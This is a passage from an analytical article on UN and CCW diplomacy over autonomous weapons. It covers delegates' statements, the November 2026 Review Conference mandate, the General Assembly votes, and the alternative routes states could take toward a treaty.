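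A government can have reason to disclaim even a non-binding text, because such texts can acquire legal weight later. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice used states' attitudes to General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what they regarded as law. If every government had accepted a sentence saying that states "must" review new weapons, a lawyer could one day cite it as evidence of customary law. Türkiye's statement makes that argument harder, at least against Türkiye.

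Panama's delegate guarded against the opposite danger by saying that nobody could read the elements in a way that conflicted with existing law, especially the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the duty to hold violators accountable. Otherwise a government could argue that, because states considered a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and dropped it, they had agreed that those weapons were lawful. Together, the two statements leave the law roughly where it was before states adopted the elements.

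Delegates disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. Switzerland said on Thursday that, on a first reading, it thought the draft kept the logic of clear prohibitions and effective regulations, but that it would check. After the adoption, France's delegate said the report "confirms the double approach". Spain's delegate agreed and said that a growing number of states, and finally all of them, had come to welcome the approach. Cuba's delegate listed the two-tier approach among the things missing from the text.

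France and Spain are right about the report's structure, since it still has one part on what IHL prohibits and another on measures for control, testing and accountability. Cuba's complaint is fairer when applied to the content, because the first tier lacks the ban on unforeseeable effects and the paragraph on manufacture, and mainly repeats general bans already in force.

The elements nonetheless included an agreed working description of the weapons, after years in which the group had failed to settle on one. Even the American delegate, whose government resists new rules, called this agreement a particular advance.

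### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol. According to Løvold, an expert group open to all states would have met for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and would have had to deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The previous mandate had allowed 30 days over three years. The talks would have built on the expert group's elements, and the seven states proposed no particular bans.

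The conference opened on 16 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedural rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly. Delegates negotiated through the last night, until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

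Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that states had agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol, Anews reports.

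Changing the verb to "negotiate" matters politically because it suggests that governments are bargaining over commitments they intend to keep. But the CCW's history shows that a mandate's wording does not decide the outcome. In 2002 the parties agreed to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without saying whether it would be legally binding, and within a year they had adopted Protocol V. The United States and Russia accepted it because they could live with its contents. In 2007 the parties agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but they gave up four years later.

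Before the conference, Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and an extension without a firm deadline. They got the consensus rule, but the other two points ended in compromise. The group may still recommend a treaty, and it has a two-year term.

The American delegate's requests in September included a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups for particular legal or technical issues. These would help any serious drafting. One subgroup could try to write a test for modified software while another worked on targets. More meetings would not help if a government objected to having rules at all.

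Supporters of a treaty had mixed reactions to the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She said a treaty was still possible, but was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how well states carry out the existing convention. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch accused states of delay. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

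Brazil's frustration is understandable, since its delegate had said in September that just continuing to deliberate would be unacceptable. The new mandate goes a little further by requiring the group to produce an instrument instead of elements for one. But the group and then the CCW's parties must approve the instrument by consensus, and each state can still decline to join.

### The votes in the General Assembly

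No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| First Committee vote | States in favour | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | Open consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | Completion of the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
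| October 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

Stop Killer Robots stressed the wording on negotiations in the 2025 text, which the full UN General Assembly adopted as resolution 80/57. The Assembly addressed its request to the parties to the CCW, so it supported the Geneva talks rather than setting up a rival process. The ICRC cited the 2026 vote when it urged states to continue their work after the Review Conference.

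Support has stayed almost level while the requests grew from a report in 2023 to negotiations in 2026. But the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, joined Russia in voting against in 2025.

The 163 governments that voted in favour may not all want a treaty, because "an instrument" could be a political declaration. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty, and according to press reports from the Review Conference, about 100 were pressing for binding rules there. Fewer still had said they were ready to negotiate on the chair's text. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), their number grew from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, mainly because a group of African states joined.

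Even the lowest of these counts would be impressive in a body that decided by majority. The CCW decides by consensus, so this support makes the opponents look isolated but cannot override them, and they have not yet changed their minds.

### Three places to write the rules

States could negotiate a treaty through the CCW, through the General Assembly or in a group of willing states. The entries below are judgements based on states' votes and statements, and on what they did about earlier weapons.

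| Route | Likely members | What the rules would gain | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Supporters of a treaty and perhaps the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel | A chance to bind the main makers | Any ban that one party rejects |
| Treaty through the General Assembly | Many of the 163, but few of the main makers | Decisions by vote, and possibly rules for police | Support from states that insist on the CCW |
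| Treaty among willing states | The seven proposers, much of Latin America and Africa, some of Europe | A ban on targeting people, and rules on manufacture and transfer | Direct limits on most of the armies that use these weapons |

Many governments want to stay in the CCW. Russia called other forums counterproductive, and India and South Korea warned against fragmentation. South Africa gave the same warning even though it wants a negotiating mandate, so not every state that favours a treaty would leave the CCW to get one. China said in September that it supports the continuous development of rules within the convention, which leaves its position on a broad protocol unclear.

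The CCW has weaknesses besides the veto on final texts. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A state can also delay substantive talks for days by disputing the agenda, the officers or the rules of procedure.

Panama's delegate raised Article 8 of the convention as a possible way round this. A working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore also listed it as an option. The article lets any party propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference and invite all states. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. By August, 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate, though not all of them would want to force a conference on the others. States must also adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention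 itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore start a conference, but a determined opponent could probably stop it from adopting a protocol.

Supporters of strong rules can also use the consensus rule to block weak ones. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About fifty states opposed it, fearing it would legitimize newer ones and undercut the stricter 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Austria, Brazil and their partners could likewise reject a protocol on autonomous weapons that did little more than approve what armies already do.

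The General Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A treaty written there would also be open from the start to states outside the CCW, such as Iran and Thailand. It could cover use outside armed conflict, including by police and border guards, which a CCW protocol might not. But adopting a treaty by vote does not make states join it. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign.

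A treaty among willing states would be the quickest way to get strong bans. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, after the CCW had failed to produce one, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007 and had an agreed text in 15 months. Stern reported that Stop Killer Robots already regarded the CCW as a dead end in December 2021, and the idea then was for willing states to put pressure on the rest.

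Such a treaty would lack most of the weapon-making states named most often in debates about these weapons. Israel, Türkiye, Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, and Poland and the Baltic states probably would too. France and Germany are harder to predict. Both want negotiations and have so far worked for an outcome inside the CCW, and both make shells that search for tanks. If they joined, they would probably insist that the first tier not ban those shells.

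A treaty could still affect states that never joined. The United States is not a party to the cluster munitions treaty, but in 2016 the American company Textron stopped making the CBU-105 cluster bomb, saying that the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The stigma had shrunk the market, but it did not stop the United States from sending other cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine seven years later, when it thought they were needed.

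The effect on autonomous weapons might be smaller, because many of them are cheap drones that an army can assemble at home. Companies that sell finished systems, such as radar-seeking munitions, would lose more from a ban on transfers because they depend more on exports. The willing states would also have to decide whether their troops could fight beside an ally that uses banned weapons. The cluster munitions treaty allows such joint operations, and few NATO members would sign a treaty without a similar clause.

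The new mandate gives cautious supporters of a treaty a reason to wait until 2028 before trying another route. The delay suits states that want no new rules, but those states also have some reason to offer more in Geneva, because a treaty could otherwise be written without them. When governments moved negotiations outside the CCW in the 1990s and again in 2007, a host country was ready to organise the talks. None of the seven states behind the October proposal has yet publicly offered to do so.
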